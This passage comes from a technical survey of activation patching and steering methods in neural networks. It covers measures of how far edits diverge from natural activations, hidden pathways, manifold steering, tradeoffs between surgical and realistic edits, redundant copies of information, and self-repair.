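Even an edit that gives the expected answer may have changed how the network will respond in another context. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a third class and a context value c, which comes from elsewhere in the network:

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The network chooses the class with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter.

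| Activation | A | B | C | Network chooses C when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.5 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| B1 patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | c > 0.75 |
| B2 patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |

With c at 0, both patched activations still give class A. With c at 1, the patched B1 gives class C, while every natural activation keeps its usual class. The paper states only that natural activations can't produce class C when c is below 1, but the scores show that they can't when c is below 1.25. The patched B1 therefore behaves abnormally for c between 0.75 and 1.25, a wider range than the paper describes.

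In a language model, the context could be another part of the prompt. A researcher who tests a steering vector only on short questions might miss a change that appears in long conversations. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which isn't feasible. They recommend testing for sensitivity to context and reporting any divergence that lies outside the null-space.

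### Training edits to diverge less

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. If a swap is supposed to produce an activation with certain concept values, they average natural activations that already have those values. The penalty for the edited activation is:

½ × (squared distance from the average) − ½ × (cosine similarity to the average)

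Adding this penalty to Boundless DAS at a low weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. Another test used a version of the penalty that applies only to the dimensions representing the concepts. Its synthetic activations had 18 numbers each, two of which determined which of ten classes the activation belonged to, while the rest were noise. DAS trained only to produce the right outputs reached 99.7% accuracy, with an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two relevant dimensions. Training on the CL loss alone reduced the distance to 0.007, with 99.9% accuracy.

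Edits trained with the CL loss also transferred better to classes not seen in training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes. The runs used different losses, so another difference between the losses may explain part of this relationship.

The penalty has the same weakness as the convex hull, because it pulls edits towards an average. In the ReLU example, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network puts in class B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence may not remove hidden pathways, and that their loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike. They also say they have no principled way to identify harmful divergence for any given claim.

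They do offer an approximate test for claims where a divergence counts as harmless if later layers ignore it:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the edited one, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Compute v, the part of the edited activation that sticks out from the surface.
3. Add v to a varied set of natural activations. If the output barely changes for any of them, classify the divergence as harmless.

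In the ReLU example, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for the patched B1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the patched B2. Adding the first vector to any of the four natural activations leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it counts as harmless under the test. Adding the second to B2 raises u₁ to 0.25 and flips the class to A, so it counts as harmful. Both results are wrong, because only the patched B1 used a hidden pathway. If the researcher compares scores instead of classes, both vectors count as harmful. Grant and colleagues caution that the test can fail, especially when changes are dormant.

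### Measuring the distance of a single edit

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual one activation is. If natural activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of an activation a is:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. For several numbers, it also accounts for their correlations. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The activation (1, 1) has a distance of about 1, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 14. Each value is ordinary by itself, but 1 and −1 almost never occur together.

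The difficulty is deciding how large a distance is too large. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its patching tool applies these rules:

- An activation is divergent if D is greater than 2.
- A divergent patch is harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise.
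- The reliability score is 1 minus the share of tested components with pernicious patches. The library flags a run if the score is below 0.7.

A cut-off of 2 is reasonable for one number, since only about 5% of draws from a Gaussian distribution have a D above 2. But in ten dimensions about 95% of draws do. One of the models Nadaf studied has activations with 4,096 numbers, so a typical D is about √4096 = 64. If the library applies the formula as written, it will flag practically every activation, edited or not. Σ also has no inverse unless the researcher estimates it from more than 4,096 activations.

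The other two rules are just as arbitrary. A patching experiment succeeds when the patch has a large effect, so if the first rule flags a successful patch, the 10% rule always classifies it as pernicious. The 10% rule also classifies dormant changes as harmless, because they have little effect in the context tested. The reliability rule raises no flag for a model with 64 components even if 19 of them have pernicious patches. Nadaf describes the tool as only a partial mitigation.

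A better way to set the cut-off is to measure how far natural activations are from their own mean. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) first reduces the number of dimensions, then puts the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these distances. The choice of 95% is still a convention, but about one natural activation in twenty lies beyond the cut-off whatever the number of dimensions.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler comparison with natural variation. In Gemma 3, activations edited by steering, patching or adding noise had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Between pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of cosine similarities ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11. The edited lengths are clearly normal. The cosine similarities are less reassuring, because a value of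 0.992 would be above 0.99 but lower than at least 95% of natural pairs. Natural activations all point in nearly the same direction, so a difference in the third decimal place may matter.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also includes a more persuasive control. Making the same edits one token later moved the activations about as far but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed, so distance alone can't explain the effects at the first position. The edits may still have activated a hidden pathway at one position and not at the other.

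### Testing the tests

Researchers rarely know which successful edits worked through a hidden pathway, so they can't easily tell whether these measures detect such edits. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

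A planted unit measures the activation along one direction and switches on only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set this threshold slightly higher than any value on the test prompts, so the unit stays off on those prompts unless someone edits the network. Some configurations add new units, and others send the signal through one or more existing neurons, pushing them outside their usual ranges. In the hardest configurations, the signal goes through 128 existing neurons, each of which stays within its usual range, so only the combination is abnormal.

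Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits. When an edit succeeded, they switched off the planted pathway and ran the edit again. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism. They then checked whether each measure gave these edits higher scores than genuine successes. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the average scores for every model and task.

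| Measure | Some neurons outside their usual range | Every neuron within its usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projecting onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

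Distance to the nearest natural activation often did worse than chance at detecting edits that used the planted pathway, because those edits were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest this happens because a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. Closeness to natural activations is therefore poor evidence that an edit worked through the normal mechanism.

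The measures in the last two rows look at later layers instead of the edited activation. Liu and Chen record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edited run while keeping every neuron within its range, and compute:

(margin lost by clamping) ÷ (median margin in natural runs)

The margin is the difference between the two answers' logits. In the ReLU example, u₃ is always 0 for natural class-A activations, so clamping it to 0 removes the patched B1's entire score. The patched B2 keeps its entire score because its u₁ of 0.25 also occurs in A1. Unlike the projection check, this test distinguishes the two patched activations.

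The high scores in the middle column are partly a result of the test's design, because clamping a silent unit to zero is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the edits. The right-hand column is a fairer test for researchers who don't know what kind of pathway to expect. On the task of choosing "he" or "she" in Qwen2.5-7B, no measure was reliably better than chance.

An example from Grant and colleagues' appendix shows why looking at one neuron at a time can fail. Suppose a layer computes:

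y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and the sign of y depends only on h₃ and h₄. Patching h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y changes from 1 to −1, its value in the source. The values h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3 each occur on natural inputs, but never together. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the planted pathways in the right-hand column exploit the same blind spot.

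### Hidden pathways in optimised edits and ordinary models

Hidden pathways are a bigger problem when edits are found by optimisation. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half their margin from those pathways. The share was lower for choosing "is" or "are", ranging from under 1% in one GPT-2 configuration to 76% in one Qwen configuration.

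In GPT-2, they then added a training penalty for moving later activations away from their natural range. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of DAS's successes that came from the planted pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, 92–100% of its remaining successes came from the planted pathways despite the penalty.

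These experiments show what happens when hidden pathways exist but don't measure how common they are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the same models without planted pathways. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical natural margin. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred it from the main directions. In one such experiment, on "is" and "are", 49 of 154 successes lost more than that margin. These 49 may have worked through the wrong mechanism, but later components can also react to the clamping itself, which would exaggerate the loss.

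With planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when some neurons' activations fell outside their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when none did. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that these tasks don't involve hidden pathways that move neurons outside their usual ranges, but almost no evidence against hidden pathways that keep every neuron within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it would miss pathways through attention heads or other positions.

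## Keeping edits within the normal range, and what that costs

Researchers can try to keep an edit within the normal range from the start, instead of testing the edited activation for abnormality afterwards. The counterfactual latent loss does this by pulling a trained edit towards natural averages. Manifold steering fits a curve or surface to natural activations and moves along it.

### Following a curve

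Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, so a straight line between them passes about 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint of that line is between 0.8 and 1.2 away from every day, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them. The shorter path around the circle instead goes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

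Llama 3.1 8B does arrange the weekdays in a rough circle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages:

1. They collected activations at layer 28 and reduced them to 64 dimensions.
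2. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per answer.
3. They fitted a smooth curve through these points.
4. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on the way from one answer to another, either along the curve or along a straight line, and recorded the output probabilities.

They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured the steered outputs' average distance from it. The middle columns of the table show this distance, which would be zero if the outputs stayed on the curve. The last two columns show how well distances between activations, measured either way, correlate with distances along the output curve.

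| Task | Distance from natural outputs, line | Distance from natural outputs, curve | Correlation, line | Correlation, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Steering along the curve reduced the distance by a factor of about 2.8 and moved probability steadily from one day to the next. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

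Wurgaft and colleagues then ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their natural path, without using the activation curve. The activations they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the two shapes didn't have to match.

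These results have less bearing on ordinary patching than they might seem to, because both paths end at the same point and differ only along the way. A researcher who just replaces Monday with Thursday makes the same edit either way. Each point on the curve is also based on averages over many prompts, so writing it into the network discards some of what the original activation encoded about its own prompt. The distance from natural outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal that loss.

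The method also requires the researcher to know how the concept's values are ordered. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts whose values are themselves the model's answers, and they leave refusal and sycophancy to future work. They did try a video model that predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced blurred images of the car, while steering along a curve moved it smoothly up the hill. These images are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation they report between distances in activation space and in behaviour space, because they calculated "behaviour" here from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position.

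Other methods need less prior knowledge. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold without concept labels, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to keep steered activations on the manifold. Fitting a curve may not always be worthwhile. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured curvature as the distance along the manifold divided by the straight-line distance, which would be 1.57 for opposite points on a circle. Their non-linear method had the clearest advantage over a linear one where this ratio was high.

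### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Straight-line steering can also change a second concept. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the model's predictions for the next number closely matched those of the distribution.

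They then took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and tried to raise the mean to 500. Adding half the difference between the mean activations for lists centred on 300 and on 700 moved the predictions towards 500 but made them much more spread out. Moving along a curve fitted to activations from lists with a standard deviation of 100 raised the mean and kept the spread close to 100. A related method, which follows a series of probes instead of the activations, worked only for means between about 300 and 500.

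The straight-line edit is fat-handed if its target is the mean, because it also changes the spread. The result may not be abnormal, though, because ordinary inputs can also produce wide predictions. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through, the model's predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Sarfati and colleagues don't report whether the steered activations resemble those from a switching list.

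In this experiment, a realistic edit could also be surgical because the prompts can combine a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The researcher still has to fit the right surface. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, but their sum didn't match the real activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation.

### Capability falls as the edit grows

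Strong steering often makes a model's text incoherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this as a result of leaving the manifold. They measured two effects of steering, using pairs of answers to the same question. If the model gives probability P to an answer that shows the target trait and N to one that shows its opposite, then:

preference = log(P / N)

utility = log((P + N) / (1 − P − N))

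Suppose P is 0.3 and N is 0.1, which gives a preference of 1.1 and a utility of −0.4. If steering changes them to 0.09 and 0.01, the preference rises to 2.2 and the utility falls to −2.2. Steering has strengthened the preference for the trait but made the model less likely to give either answer.

They tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from a steering benchmark. Preference at first changed in proportion to the steering strength m, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Changing the models' weights instead of their activations produced similar curves.

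Their explanation assumes that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold, and that stronger steering moves activations further away on average. They represent the loss of reliability with a factor V that is at most 1:

V(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

preference = (αm + β)V(m) + b

utility = β′V(m) + b′

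Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is on the manifold, and L and p control how quickly V falls. The curves fitted the data well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases and 0.83 in the worst.

The measurements show that utility falls with stronger steering, but not that leaving the manifold is the reason. The fits use steering strengths and output probabilities, not measured distances from the manifold. They are also flexible, with eight or nine adjustable numbers per curve, because V has separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths. Side effects on other concepts could produce a similar decline. Utility also counts only the two chosen answers, so it would fall if the model switched to a third answer that was just as good.

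Side effects can grow with steering strength before they become visible in the generated text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that the probability of a concept's words can change while remaining too low for those words to appear often in samples. Researchers should therefore check the probabilities as well as the text.

### When two concepts vary together

Keeping an edit realistic can conflict with keeping it surgical. Suppose an activation contains two features, x₁ and x₂. Across natural inputs each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance D from the average activation is then:

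D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

A researcher starts at (0, 0) and wants to know what x₁ does. Setting x₁ to 2 and leaving x₂ at 0 gives a distance of 4.6, which only about one natural activation in 37,000 exceeds. Natural inputs with x₁ at 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8, and setting x₂ to 1.8 as well reduces the distance to 2.0, which about 14% of natural activations exceed. But the edit is now fat-handed because it sets x₂ directly, so any change in the output could be due to x₂.

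Compromises don't remove the conflict. With x₁ at 2, the distance is given by:

D² = 4 + (x₂ − 1.8)² / 0.19

Moving x₂ halfway, to 0.9, gives a distance of 2.9. Every step that makes the edit more realistic also makes the side effect larger.

Either edit can give misleading results, depending on what the later layers compute. For example, one component might output 3x₂ and ignore x₁, while another might output ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.5), which is positive for only about one in 2,500 natural inputs.

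| Edit | (x₁, x₂) | Distance | 3x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgical | (2, 0) | 4.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | (2, 1.8) | 2.0 | 5.4 | 0 |

The realistic edit makes the first component appear to use x₁, which it doesn't. The surgical edit correctly shows that the second component depends on x₁, but it does so by switching on a unit that, much like a hidden pathway, is almost always inactive. A researcher using the surgical edit to explain the network's ordinary answers would overestimate how much that unit matters.

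A researcher can make a surgical edit less abnormal by making it smaller or by starting from a prompt where x₂ already suits the new value of x₁. For example, setting x₁ to 0.8 and leaving x₂ at 0 gives a distance of only 1.8. If a prompt produces (1.2, 1.8), raising x₁ to 2 leaves the distance at about 2.0 without changing x₂. Both options limit how far x₁ can move, and neither works if x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated.

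A similar conflict may arise with real traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making the directions for five personality traits perpendicular reduced the dependence between them but made steering much less effective. The paper's explanation is that the traits share components that coherent text requires, and removing those components pushes activations out of their natural range.

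But correlated directions don't always cause large side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards "nervous" changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

### Surgical or realistic?

The argument for surgical edits is that experiments are supposed to break natural correlations. A drug trial gives the drug to people who wouldn't otherwise have taken it, because those who choose to take it may differ in other ways. Similarly, if x₁ and x₂ always change together, an experiment can't show which one the network uses.

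*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) formally states the surgical ideal for a network's last layer. Suppose a model is completing "He is my" and a researcher wants to change male words to female ones. Ideally, the probability of "father" moves to "mother", while the probability of "friend" stays the same. Their method searches the activations with a chosen score on a gender probe for the one that changes the output distribution least. They prove that this also minimises changes to everything except gender, provided the probe is exactly right for every activation and the output probabilities separate into a gender part and a remainder.

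The researchers acknowledge that the probe condition is strict. In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, the method still changed other outputs less than adding the probe's direction did. For example, when they steered a verb towards its third-person form, adding the direction moved probability to unrelated words such as "to", while the method mostly moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". But these tests don't show how to make a surgical edit in the middle of a network, where later layers still have to process the result.

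The argument for realistic edits is that training never prepared the network for the combinations of activations that unrealistic edits create. Its response to them may be an accident of how the weights extrapolate and have little to do with how it handles real inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues add that fitting manifolds to natural activations limits which alignments a researcher can propose. This could help with the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, that a sufficiently flexible alignment fits almost any hypothesis.

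Researchers who explain predictions in terms of input features have had the same dispute. They often use Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the features by adding them in different orders and averaging the change each one makes. Features that haven't been added yet still need values. The interventional version fills them in without regard to their correlations with the known features, while the observational version preserves those correlations.

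*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference between observing a feature and setting it, using a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both are 0 or 1. If the two features agree 90% of the time and x₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, observing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so x₂ gets credit. But setting x₂ to 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x₂ gets none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit.

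Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. Changing the features ranked highest by interventional values reduced the predicted risk much more than changing those ranked highest by observational values. They also took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, observational values found more of the 40 than interventional values did.

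The loan experiment partly favours the interventional version by design, because it changes features one at a time without adjusting the others. The distinction is still useful because a claim that a network uses x₁ is about the model, so testing it requires an edit that leaves x₂ alone. But Chen and colleagues use linear models, which follow the same rule everywhere, while a neural network may behave differently outside its normal range. A large surgical edit to a neural network is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary inputs.

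A realistic edit instead supports a claim about what happens when the network's activations change as they would between two kinds of input. If the output changes when x₁ and x₂ move together, the researcher can attribute the change to the pair but not to x₁ alone. The side effects of ordinary steering aren't necessarily realistic in this sense. The main pattern that Ong and colleagues found in steering effects was far weaker in unsteered answers, so the side effects don't simply reproduce natural correlations.

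### Finding inputs where the concepts come apart

More varied data can ease the conflict, even if the concepts remain correlated. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), on learning separate representations of correlated properties, assumes only that every combination of values occurs, however rarely. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) similarly connects separable factors with a box-shaped set of possible values. Grant and colleagues found that a set of activations must have this same shape for swaps between them to stay inside the set.

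In practice, it isn't enough that a combination can occur, however rarely. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, every combination is possible, but (2, 0) is so unusual that a small dataset wouldn't contain anything like it. A training set of billions of documents might include many such cases, and researchers could search for them and check whether the network handles them normally.

Researchers could also write the examples missing from the training data for the warmth and sycophancy vectors, which contained almost no text that was warm without being sycophantic. They could write about a doctor gently correcting a patient's mistake, or, for the reverse case, a curt assistant that agrees with everything the user says. Activations from these texts would show whether the network represents warmth and sycophancy separately, and could serve as sources for patches that change one without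 the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues created data of this kind by assigning arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. They gave the model long sequences of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares, so its activations came to reflect the grid's layout. Every combination of row and column occurred. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could move along it to change the represented row with little effect on the column, and vice versa.

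Rare inputs may also differ from common ones in other ways. Text that is warm but not sycophantic may contain more disagreement, so a patch taken from it could change how much the model disagrees as well as how sycophantic it is. Researchers therefore need several kinds of exception, such as warm corrections, warm refusals and warm factual answers, and should check whether patches from each have similar effects.

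## Edits that miss copies of the information, and components that compensate

A patch can come from a natural input and change nothing but the target concept, yet have no effect because the network still holds the old value somewhere else. Suppose a network stores the sentiment of a review in two places, A and B. Each is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and the network predicts a good rating if this score is above zero:

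score = 0.7A + 0.3B

| Edit | A | B | Score | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 1 | good |
| Flip B | +1 | −1 | 0.4 | good |
| Flip A | −1 | +1 | −0.4 | bad |
| Flip both | −1 | −1 | −1 | bad |

Flipping B is an incomplete intervention, because it changes one carrier of the sentiment and leaves the other, A, at its old value. The prediction doesn't change, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network ignores sentiment or that B doesn't hold it. The edit is ideal if X is B, and it shows that B alone can't reverse this prediction. But if X is the sentiment, the edit fails M1, because the review still sets A.

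*PatchLens* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the network encoded the information elsewhere. Here the network encoded it both in B and elsewhere. The score fell from 1 to 0.4, so a researcher who recorded scores as well as predictions would have noticed that B matters.

Flipping A changes the prediction but is also incomplete, because it lowers the score by only 1.4, while a full change of sentiment lowers it by 2. It also makes A and B disagree, which no review does in this example. If a later component used such disagreement to detect sarcasm, the edit would activate it too, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the result to sentiment.

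### How copies arise

As a network processes a prompt, its attention heads copy information to later columns, and the original stays where it was. Something similar happens in a vision transformer that counts objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching in the token for an additional object changed the count from one to two, but only in early layers.

The clearest measurements in language models are of sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict whether one of the two feels excited or nervous about a gala. The comma after "John hates parties" has no sentiment of its own, but attention heads get some of their information about John's attitude from that position.

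To measure how much, they patched what the heads read from the phrases, the commas or both, using stories with the opposite attitudes. They froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't pay less attention to the patched commas.

| What they patched | Change in the preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| Phrases and commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two partial effects add up to the full one, as they would in a weighted sum. A researcher who patched only the words that express an attitude would have found about half the effect. Even the larger patch may have been incomplete, since fully reversing the preference would be a change of about −200%. But the frozen attention may also have limited the effect.

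An edit to a phrase can miss more of the information when the prompt is longer. In a version with full stops in place of the commas, patching the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect as patching the phrases before them. Adding 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase raised the ratio to 1.15.

The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop.

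### Where facts go

Early work looked for where a network stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME and used causal tracing, the method Zhang and Nanda later examined, which adds noise and then restores activations. The paper reports that weight edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best in the middle layers.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last column. On prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked attention from the last column to chosen earlier columns over several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop at earlier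 layers.

They describe a three-step process. Early MLP layers first add many related facts to the subject's last column. The prompt's last column then receives the question, and attention heads use the question to extract the answer from the subject's last column. An edit to that column can have its full effect only before this extraction, which fits Agarwal's finding that patches there stop working in late layers.

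Newer work finds the same broad route with different details. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including ones that fill in masked words instead of writing left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token and a late one at the answer position. MLP layers contributed most at the early site, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contribute more there in Qwen-based models.

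The location can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences the model had to complete.

Tracing a fact to a layer is also a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within layers for tracing to explain.

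An edit in the wrong place can still succeed by outweighing the copies it misses. In the sentiment example, setting B to −3 gives a score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the prediction changes to a bad rating although A is still +1. A researcher who increases the strength of an edit until it works may be doing this, and B is then far outside its normal range.

### Reaching every copy

The most direct way to change every copy is to patch all token positions at once. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing every residual-stream vector at one layer makes the later layers compute exactly what they would on the source prompt. However, this also changes everything else that differs between the prompts.

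Patching many columns can also give confusing results. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tests whether models that process speech use the speaker's tone of voice. Patching only the answer position shifted the output in opposite directions when the source and target swapped roles, as it should. Patching all positions didn't do so consistently, and sometimes shifted the output the wrong way.

A narrower option is to edit only the concept's direction in every column, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment. This assumes that the direction represents the same thing everywhere. If the direction also encodes a little formality, the edit will change that too, in every column.

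Researchers can instead cut the attention connections that spread the information. Geva and colleagues point out that the information may already have moved at an earlier layer, so they blocked several layers together. In the intact GPT-2 model, attention layers extracted the right answer on 68.2% of prompts, and they still did so on 30.2% when the last column couldn't attend to the subject. Some of those answers may have come through intermediate columns, and the model may have guessed others from the rest of the prompt. Cutting a connection blocks everything it carries, so this method can't isolate one concept.

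The third option is to edit at a bottleneck, which all the information must pass through. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found one in a transformer that makes predictions from tables. With a single test row, only one of 265 tokens restored the whole effect when patched. With 64 test rows, the outcome was an average over 64 predictions, and patching any single token restored little of the effect.

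In a language model, the vector at the top of the last column is always a bottleneck for the next token, but by then it may hold the answer (the language) instead of the concept (the country). Swapping that vector would change "French" to "Japanese" whether or not the network had used the country to choose the language. It would be better to swap after the network has worked out the country but before attention heads have spread it to other columns, though some networks may have no such point.

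A researcher can check for missed copies by probing the other columns for the old value after the edit, then edit those columns too. In the sentiment example, adding A to the edit moves the score from 0.4 to −1, so the edit to B alone was incomplete. Copies can also remain inside the edited column, for instance in an SAE's reconstruction error.

### When later components respond

An ablation can also have a small effect because later components change their behaviour and make up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair. Measuring it requires separating two effects of a component:

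- The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value.
- The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond.

The indirect effect is the difference between the total effect and the direct effect. Suppose component P adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and adds −0.7 times that amount to the same logit.

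| Condition | P | N | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| P zeroed, N held at its original value | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| P zeroed, N free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With N held fixed, P raises the logit by 1, which is its direct effect. When N can respond, P raises the logit by only 0.3, because its indirect effect through N is −0.7. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. Removing P changes the logit by −0.3 and the direct effect by −1, so self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

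This compensation doesn't violate any of Woodward's conditions. The edit sets only P, and N changes only because P did. N's response lies on the path from the edit through P to the output, so M4 allows it. The correct total effect is therefore 0.3, but that number doesn't measure how much P itself writes to the output.

A total effect of zero can have quite different explanations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with two small networks in which x normally equals the input u:

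- Erasure: y = x − x. The output is always 0.
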